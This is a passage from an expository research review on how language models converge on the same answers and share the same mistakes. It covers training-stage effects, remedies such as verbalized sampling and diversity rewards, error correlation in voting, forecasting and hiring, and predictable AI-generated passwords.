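Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the 30 was about the five test topics, so they taught the model little more than the format. The resulting model still tended to use one comparison each for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though its metaphors for hope were more varied. The researchers then added a single metaphor for each topic and trained again. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison for that topic, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model then produced, but when it used the sixth most common, that one appeared in only 1% to 12%.

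Some training examples also used food metaphors. One compared time to a sandwich, and another compared doubt to a piece of sushi left out too long. None of the food metaphors became common in the model's replies, and it went on comparing time to a river in 48% of its replies.

Fine-tuning can introduce convergence, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify what is already there. In their own follow-up, the food metaphor for time took hold once they repeated it five to seven times, and even seven copies made up less than 1% of the training examples. A cliché in a finished model can also come from its fine-tuning data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces a recurring "Elias/lighthouse" story pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

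Base models show most directly which habits come from pretraining. When Fortier and colleagues gave three of them a bare sentence to complete, the metaphors for time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the sentence followed "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama 3.1 chose a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 chose a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3 chose a thief 76% of the time. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different favorite for nostalgia. Pretraining can evidently produce strong repetition within a model and some of the agreement between different companies' models.

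Recent pretraining text contains a lot of chatbot output, though, so a recent base model may have learned some of its habits from older assistants. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this happened with Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge.

### The census, stage by stage

The one-word census shows a similar pattern with a cruder test. Parikh ran the 96 prompts on copies of open models from successive training stages, collecting 20 answers per prompt. The table shows how often each copy gave the most common answer from the 105-model panel.

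| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning makes the biggest difference in all three. Some of that difference comes from the model learning to answer at all, since base models continue text and don't follow instructions. To get around this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each base model gave to the panel's top answers, about six per category. The panel's favorite came first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the largest model, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the favorite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. The favorite was usually ahead before fine-tuning, which then increased its lead.

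"Serendipity" is an exception. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 answers to "Pick a word". After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, although only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word. DPO then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

### The case against preference training

Other researchers think most of the variety is lost later in training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, all the replies after DPO meant the same thing. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, so developers may want the replies to agree.

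*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the diversity score for the 70B version of Tülu, defined as 1 minus the average similarity, fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. The model went through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO between those two measurements, so these figures don't show which stage reduced diversity more.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They took finished Llama chat models and trained them further with a reward for quality alone. The average number of distinct replies per request fell from 5.28 to 2.08 in the 8B model, and from 2.95 to 2.31 in the 70B model. Reward training can therefore greatly reduce the variety of a model's replies even after fine-tuning, though the size of the effect varies.

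Supervised fine-tuning does not always make a model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' outputs can be more varied than the data they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can move models toward the right amount of variety whether they start with too much or too little. The outcome depended on the model and the dataset.

Two models in the census also show how much the variety of answers depends on choices made after pretraining. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretraining run, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Average surprisal was 1.61 bits for V3-0324 and 3.23 bits for V3.2.

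On this evidence, pretraining mostly determines which answers are most common, and post-training mostly determines how much more common they are than the others. "Serendipity" is one exception. Fortier and colleagues found another: the most common metaphor sometimes changes between the base, fine-tuned and finished versions of Llama.

A better experiment would start with a base model trained only on text from before chatbots were common. Researchers would put copies of it through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, separately and together. They would use the same prompts at every stage and count ideas instead of comparing embeddings. They could also rebalance the ratings so that the more typical of two equally good replies wins only half the time. If Zhang and colleagues are right, preference training on the rebalanced ratings should no longer make the likeliest of several equally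 good answers even likelier, while on ordinary ratings this effect should grow as $\beta$ shrinks. If Fortier and colleagues are right, every copy should still give much the same answers most often, and only different pretraining text would change which answers those are.

### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to fix convergence in training, because min-p sampling barely reduced it. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety. A reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected found no advantage over ordinary sampling. Jiang and colleagues also did not test prompts, so min-p's failure does not show whether changing the prompt would reduce convergence.

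Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic. The first asked for a creative metaphor, the second for an original one without clichés, and the third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. They used the same topics and models as in their earlier comparison.

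All five rewordings spread out the replies' embeddings. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the participation ratio from 13.8 to 44.8. This ratio is roughly the number of independent directions in which the pooled replies vary. Longer replies can't explain the gains, because the poet prompt produced the shortest replies. The effect was weaker when the researchers compared one model's average reply with another's, so rewording seems to increase the variety within each model's replies more than it increases the differences between models.

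The variety of ideas hardly changed. A language model sorted the replies by core idea, and the researchers computed the effective number of ideas, meaning how many equally common ideas would give the same spread. It rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt and to 3.97 with the instruction to avoid the usual answer, but neither increase was statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that the model could classify. But the share of replies it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those replies may contain new ideas and others may just be obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the replies stayed as good.

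Rewording a prompt takes a user almost no effort. The company that offers the chatbot can also do it for everyone, by changing the system prompt or by rewriting requests before they reach the model. But if everyone uses the same rewording, they may all get the same new answer. When Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, for example, the models mostly switched to durian and rambutan.

### Asking for several answers at once

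Someone who asks for a joke about coffee tends to get the model's most typical joke. With verbalized sampling, the user instead asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each, and then the user or the software can draw one at random. Zhang and colleagues reason that a sharpened model still returns its most typical output, but the most typical list of five jokes contains five different jokes.

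Verbalized sampling produced large gains on the paper's own measure of diversity. Averaged across the models tested, the score rose from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. Human raters also saw more variety. They scored pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the scores rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. In a simpler test, Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated 600 rolls of a die and produced 297 fours and no ones. With verbalized sampling, the six numbers were about equally common.

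Much of this comes from asking for a list. A request for several jokes without probabilities already scored 58.8%. The probabilities helped more with poems, where a plain list scored 18.3%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, overall, verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and lists of up to 50 answers, coverage was 84% with probabilities and 90% without. A user who just asks for ten options probably gets most of the advantage.

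Lists take longer to generate and use more tokens. Quality fell slightly, from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems and from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories, and it fell more for smaller models than for larger ones. Accuracy on factual questions did not fall (31% before and 33% after), and the models still refused more than 97% of harmful requests.

Users can apply this method themselves, but it adds little variety if they all get similar lists and take the first item. A company can do better by generating the list in the background and showing each user only one item, chosen at random.

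### Rewarding variety in training

Li and colleagues' own remedy, DARLING, changes the reward. For each request, the model writes eight replies, and a classifier trained on human judgments decides which of them say essentially the same thing. The reward for a reply is then

$$\text{quality} \times \text{share of the other replies that differ from it}$$

Suppose two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3, while the remaining jokes keep their full scores. If three equally good answers had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, their multipliers would average 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The rarest answer gets the highest reward on average, so this reward works against the sharpening.

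The table compares DARLING with training for quality alone. The win rate is a quality score from the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Distinct replies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before further training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Trained for quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Trained with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before further training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
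| Trained for quality alone | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Trained with DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Surprisingly, the added variety did not lower quality. Li and colleagues think that rewarding different replies makes the model explore more during training. The model also did better on competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Other language models scored the quality of ordinary writing, so people might rank those replies differently. In one example, the original 70B model recommended Amazon in all four replies to someone shopping for a leather wallet. After training with DARLING, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

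Using DARLING requires retraining the model, so only the developer or a company that builds on a model with openly available weights can do it. They also need a classifier and enough computing power to generate several replies for every training request. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists related methods, including DivPO, which favors rare replies of high quality, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. In Li and colleagues' comparison on the 8B model, DivPO kept 4.34 distinct replies but had a lower win rate than training for quality alone.

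Another option is to train a model to reproduce the spread of answers that people give. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a small Llama model and American opinion surveys. On questions outside the training set, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Using one adjusted temperature for every question reduced the distance only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the public's answers in advance. A worrying side effect was that the model lost much of its ability to write creatively when Jo trained it on answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

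### Different favorites for different users

Personalization could reduce matching without making any single assistant less predictable. Suppose each assistant keeps the sharpened shares of 78/17/5, but the favored answer is A for a third of users, B for another third and C for the rest. If the 17% and 5% shares rotate in the same way, each answer makes up a third of the total. The chance that two random users match falls from 0.64 to 0.33, even though each assistant still gives its favored answer 78% of the time.

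It is unclear whether real personalization works this well. Context can change a model's favorites: when Fortier and colleagues showed base models example metaphors about nature, the models' new metaphors shifted toward mist, seeds and fog. But these experiments did not give different users their own histories or profiles. A profile that changes only the tone of a reply would still give everyone the same oak tree, and users with similar profiles would still get matching answers.

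Users can supply some context by describing their situation or pasting in their own writing. The company behind the product can add context automatically if it stores information about each user. A user who rewords a prompt can't tell whether the new answer is any rarer than the old one, because they don't see the replies everyone else received. The company has those replies in its logs, so it could measure the matching probability and check whether a change had lowered it. That ability is relevant to how much responsibility the company bears for the combined effect.

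## When many users inherit the same mistake

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, and each reply has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 people get a wrong answer. The standard deviation is about 100, so the total will nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300. If everyone gets the same reply, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all million people do.

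Each person's risk is 1% in both cases, and the expected number of wrong doses is 10,000 in both. The difference is in how far the errors are *correlated*, meaning how much they tend to occur together. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If $n$ people each have a probability $p$ of getting a wrong reply, the variance of the number who do is

$$n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

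With a million users, a correlation of only $\rho = 0.01$ raises the standard deviation from 100 to almost 10,000, which is about as large as the expected number of errors.

Whether shared errors are worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of people affected. Hospitals might cope with 10,000 overdoses but not with a million. People can also catch scattered errors by comparing answers, since 99 out of 100 acquaintances will have the right dose, but if everyone has the same wrong dose, comparing answers only reassures them. But the company can fix a shared error for all later users with one correction, while someone has to find scattered errors one at a time. A shared mistake about a voting deadline is therefore much worse than one about a museum's opening hours, because people may discover the wrong deadline only when it is too late, while the first visitors to find the museum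 locked will complain.

If a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, each with a 1% chance of a shared error, it will get about ten of them wrong for everybody. Its overall accuracy would look the same if the errors were scattered across users, so you can't tell from an accuracy score which kind of errors it makes.

### What a second opinion is worth

Someone who doubts a chatbot's reply can ask another chatbot. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 questions. If each has error rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. At a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong about once in 200 questions, so when the first chatbot is wrong, the second is wrong too about half the time.

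A related formula gives the number of independent sources that would be as useful as a group of correlated ones. If the errors of $n$ sources each have variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their average has variance $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)\rho]/n$. The average of $m$ independent sources has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

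As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | A million sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes. It also ignores constant bias. If every source always overestimates by ten points, averaging doesn't remove that bias, and the correlation doesn't reflect it because it measures only how errors vary around their own average.

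### How often models share mistakes

The largest comparison of models' mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses exam questions. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

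Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, so students who got the same questions wrong would also match more often than if they had picked at random. But tempting options can't easily explain why some pairs of models match so much more than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more mistakes than other pairs. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

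Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

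If those two models in fact agree on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version of $\kappa$ uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a shared mistake counts as agreement only if both models favor the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. $\kappa$ tended to be higher among more accurate models.

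More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so a user may still be better off with them. But checking their answers against another good model will miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

Having one chatbot grade another's answer doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

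Taking a vote among many models adds less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones when deciding which software packages are relevant to cryptography.

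The models' verdicts were still more reliable when they agreed. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 91% of the time, but when any of them dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time. A user can therefore take disagreement between chatbots as a warning. However, 9.1% of the models' unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

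*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that voting was even less useful. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since a user rarely knows in advance which model is best.

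### Forecasts and markets

People often average several forecasts in the hope that the errors will cancel. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation was 0.78 when questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training were excluded.

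This doesn't show that the models think alike, because any two forecasters face the same outcomes. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people with no knowledge of the events independently guess probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86 because both sets of guesses are compared with the same outcomes. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from other research and is a fair comparison only if the questions and the definition of error were similar.

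Some of the models' error was probably avoidable, though. The Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161), but its members could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and some background. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias.

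Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The community had moved toward the models' forecasts, but it had also moved toward the truth. After allowing for the movement toward the truth, the community's forecasts had moved an estimated 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecasts, which was not statistically different from zero.

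The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it would probably have missed one. Its design was also awkward, because the models that supplied the forecasts did not exist in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so they may be among the people least likely to copy a chatbot. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether ordinary users take on models' errors today.

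In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built markets in which every trader was an AI agent. Ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. Varying the number of agents from 5 to 40 made little difference. Separate runs without a market produced a similar correlation, so the agents weren't simply copying one another through the market price, which they could see.

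Agents from different model families had a correlation of about 0.40, which would make ten of them equivalent to 2.2 independent agents. That is a real improvement, but still far short of ten. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which focuses on popular falsehoods, so the correlations may be higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

Repeated answers from a single model have correlated errors because the model's chance of being wrong differs from question to question. If the model is wrong on question $i$ with probability $p_i$, and each answer is a fresh draw, the correlation is

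$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ across questions}}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average error rate. If the model is wrong 30% of the time on every question, the correlation is 0, and asking repeatedly helps. If it is always wrong on 30% of questions and always right on the rest, the correlation is 1, and asking again is useless. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in rough numerical estimates. Once the analysis subtracted a model's average error on each question, its repeated answers had almost no correlation, as fresh draws should. Averaging many answers removed that random part but left the error specific to the question. Much of this error was common to different models, whose answers had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models would be worth about 1.65.

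In Tülu 3, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.80 after preference training with DPO in the 8B version, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70B version. The same formula helps explain this rise, because preference training that makes a model's most likely answers even more likely pushes each $p_i$ toward 0 or 1.

### When the questions are just hard

Two models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 45% error rate. Each model is wrong on 25% of the test. If the two models' errors are independent within each half, both models will be wrong on 10.25% of the questions. An analyst who ignores difficulty would expect 6.25% and would find an error correlation of 0.21.

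Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this can matter. *Algorithmic monoculture* is a situation in which many decisions rest on the same model or on models that behave alike, and researchers often look for it by checking whether models agree more than a baseline predicts. Jo and colleagues returned to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and added difficulty to the baseline. They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model $j$ gets question $i$ right is

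$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predictions from the actual results and measured the correlation in what was left.

When the baseline included ability but not difficulty, the remaining correlations were strongly positive. Adding difficulty made them much smaller, and some slightly negative. On this analysis, much of the apparent monoculture came from models failing on hard questions.

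But monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest, because the analysis estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model had absorbed the same falsehood, the method would rate a question about it as hard and show no correlation beyond that difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analyzing OpenAI's models alone. These models presumably have a lot in common, yet the correlations between them looked like noise. The correlations emerged as the researchers added other companies' models, whose answers showed that some of the "hard" questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

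They also proved that, for any set of right and wrong answers, a flexible enough baseline can make the models look independent by including some combination of hidden factors. A finding of "no monoculture" therefore means little unless the analyst can justify the factors in the baseline. A finding of monoculture is just as weak if the baseline leaves out an obvious factor such as question difficulty.

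Jo and colleagues found that the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to the subjects they were good at. The researchers take this as evidence of some monoculture. On the HELM leaderboard, the models differed mainly in overall ability, and there was too little variety among them to tell whether they were independent or all alike.

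Measuring difficulty without using models avoids the circularity. Kohli sorted the items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, and this measure explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend. These checks suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation, but a question that people find easy can still be hard for every language model.

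Kohli also estimated that groups of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, depending on the dataset. That works out to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The comparison favors people, however, because the majority's answer was counted as correct, so most people could never be wrong together.

### Choosing whom to ask next

Shared difficulty is a problem for someone seeking a second opinion, whatever the analyst calls it. In the example with easy and hard questions, a wrong answer from the first chatbot means the question is probably hard, so the second chatbot's chance of being wrong is 41% rather than its usual 25%. The user can't correct the answer for the question's difficulty, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous if both chatbots got it wrong only because the question was hard.

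What to do about a shared mistake depends on its cause. If two chatbots make the same mistake because they learned it from the same text, a model with different training may correct it. If the question is hard for any model, the user needs a better source, such as the leaflet in the medicine packet or a pharmacist who didn't get the answer from a chatbot.

A chatbot that sounds different from another may still make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' replies to 100 Infinity-Chat queries, then checked which pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After they adjusted for accuracy, the embedding distance between two models' replies had almost no relation to how often the models shared mistakes (rank correlation −0.02). Users therefore can't rely on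 the high similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* to predict which models will fail together.

A measure based on file compression did somewhat better. Compression finds repeated patterns, so two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. Tieman and Markou used this to measure the distance between models, after removing the part that depends only on which characters appear and not on their order. Pairs that were further apart tended to share fewer mistakes, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and embedding distance. The relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

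The relationship is modest, and even the most distant pairs of models shared more mistakes than the baseline predicted. That baseline allowed for tempting wrong answers but not for some questions being harder than others, so difficulty may explain some of the excess here too. The researchers did not test whether choosing distant models leads to better decisions.

### One applicant, many employers

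Correlated errors can also concentrate on one person. Suppose three employers each reject 20% of the same applicants. If they decide independently, 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) are rejected by all three. If they all use the same model and follow its output, 20% are. Out of 1,000 applicants, that is 200 people with no offers instead of 8. Each employer still rejects 200 people, so an audit of any one employer would find nothing unusual.

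Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenization* and measure it as

$$\frac{\text{observed rate of rejection by everyone}}{\text{rate expected if decisions were independent}}$$

In the example, the ratio is 0.20/0.008, or 25. A ratio of 1 means the decisions look independent. The maximum ratio depends on the rejection rate, so comparing ratios from different settings can be misleading. If each employer rejected only 5% of applicants, a shared model would give a ratio of 400, although far fewer people would be rejected by every employer.

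This can happen even when employers buy different products, if those products share components. In experiments on three datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Building different systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

The ratio has the same weakness as the simple measures of shared error. Some applicants are unqualified for every job they apply for, and independent employers would rightly reject them all. Human recruiters also share preferences and prejudices, so their decisions aren't independent even without AI.

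Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with 20 language models and real resumes. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used one model. Using different models therefore helps a lot, and some of the remaining 20% may have been poor candidates.

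The results change when each firm has one job to fill and has to keep making offers until someone accepts. If the firms share a model, the applicants it ranks highest get many offers and can choose the firms they like best. In the simulation, successful applicants ended up at firms they liked more when all the firms used one model. But sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

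Employers can lose from monoculture as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithmic ranking that is the same for both firms. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own independent ranking instead, it would often get its first choice, whom the other firm had overlooked.

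Now suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm's ranking or a human one. The firm would prefer its rival to use the less accurate human ranking, because the rival would then be less likely to take the best candidate. Both firms would therefore do better if both used people. Yet if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, and both end up with worse hires on average than if both had used people. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but only for some levels of accuracy, since a sufficiently accurate algorithm is still better for everyone.

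It is less clear how large the loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on it in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when they used the newest models from different companies. Those newest models were more accurate than a random selection but also more correlated, so accuracy can matter more to employers than diversity.

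A small loss in overall welfare is little comfort to someone whom every employer rejects. Some philosophers argue that a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody. An employer who refuses to interview people whose surnames begin with M is foolish, but has no duty to applicants to hire efficiently, and they can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses software with the same quirk, the applicant loses access to work altogether, and that harm needs a justification. A quirk in the software doesn't justify it, and even a rule that helps employers may not be enough when the exclusion is this broad. The argument applies even if the software treats men and women, or different racial groups, equally on average, because it can still misjudge the same individuals everywhere.

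On this view, the remedy is to make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, so that a rejected applicant has a fresh chance with the next employer. Randomness suits jobs better than public benefits, where equal treatment matters more and the remedy for a mistake is an appeal. But an employer that uses it will sometimes pass over a candidate it would have preferred. Since randomness mostly helps people whom other employers have turned down, no single employer has much reason to add it.

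## When outsiders can predict the shared answer

A shared answer can do harm without being wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a sixteen-character password, full of digits and symbols, that meets every rule on a website's sign-up form. The password would be safe if nobody else could guess it, but a stranger who asks the same chatbot for a password may get the same one.

A predictable answer is risky when it gives access to something, as a password does, or when it points to something that an outsider can take over before the user gets there, such as the name of a software package that doesn't exist. Researchers have studied both examples. Most shared answers carry no such risk. A stranger gains nothing by guessing that somebody's poem compares time to a river.

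### Passwords that only look random

In a February 2026 test reported in *Vibe Password Generation*, the AI security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. It got 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. The matching probability for the set is 14.5%, so about one pair of users in seven would share a password.

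Security specialists measure how hard a password is to guess by its *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a password with $n$ bits is as hard to guess as the results of $n$ coin flips. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A character drawn at random from a set of 70 has 6.13 bits of entropy, so a random 16-character password has 98. More than half of Claude's passwords began with a capital G, so the first character had only 2.08 bits. Irregular repeated this calculation for every position and got 27 bits for the whole password. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the probabilities the model assigned while writing one 20-character password and got about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random string of that length. Twenty bits corresponds to about a million equally likely passwords, which an ordinary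 computer can try quickly.

Password-strength meters don't detect this. The password manager KeePass rated one of Claude's passwords at around 100 bits of entropy, and another tool estimated that cracking it would take centuries. Such tools check a single string for its length, mix of characters and familiar words, but entropy depends on how the string was generated, which can't be determined from the string alone. None of the 50 passwords repeated a character. That makes them look random, but it is a sign that they aren't, because a truly random 16-character password would have no repeats only about one time in six.

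The 27-bit estimate probably still overstates how safe Claude's passwords were. 27 bits would mean about 134 million equally likely passwords, and 50 draws from them would almost never include a repeat. The method treats each position as independent, but Claude's characters tend to come in the same blocks. Entropy is also an average, so it doesn't show how exposed the unluckiest users are. Anyone who got the most common password shares it with 36% of the other users.

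Irregular's cracking times assume that an attacker can make unlimited fast guesses, as may happen after a poorly protected password database leaks. A login page that locks after five failed attempts would usually protect a password that is one of a million equally likely ones, but it would do much less for a user who has the most likely password.

Raising the temperature didn't fix the problem. The main test used 0.7, but even at 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude, the most common password still appeared twice in ten tries.

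### Different passwords can be predictable too

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords, extended the test to 40 models from 11 providers, with 200 passwords from each. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, with only 35% of its passwords unique. The GPT-5 models produced no duplicates, but their passwords still followed patterns, and 52% of GPT-5.2's contained the same pair of adjacent characters.

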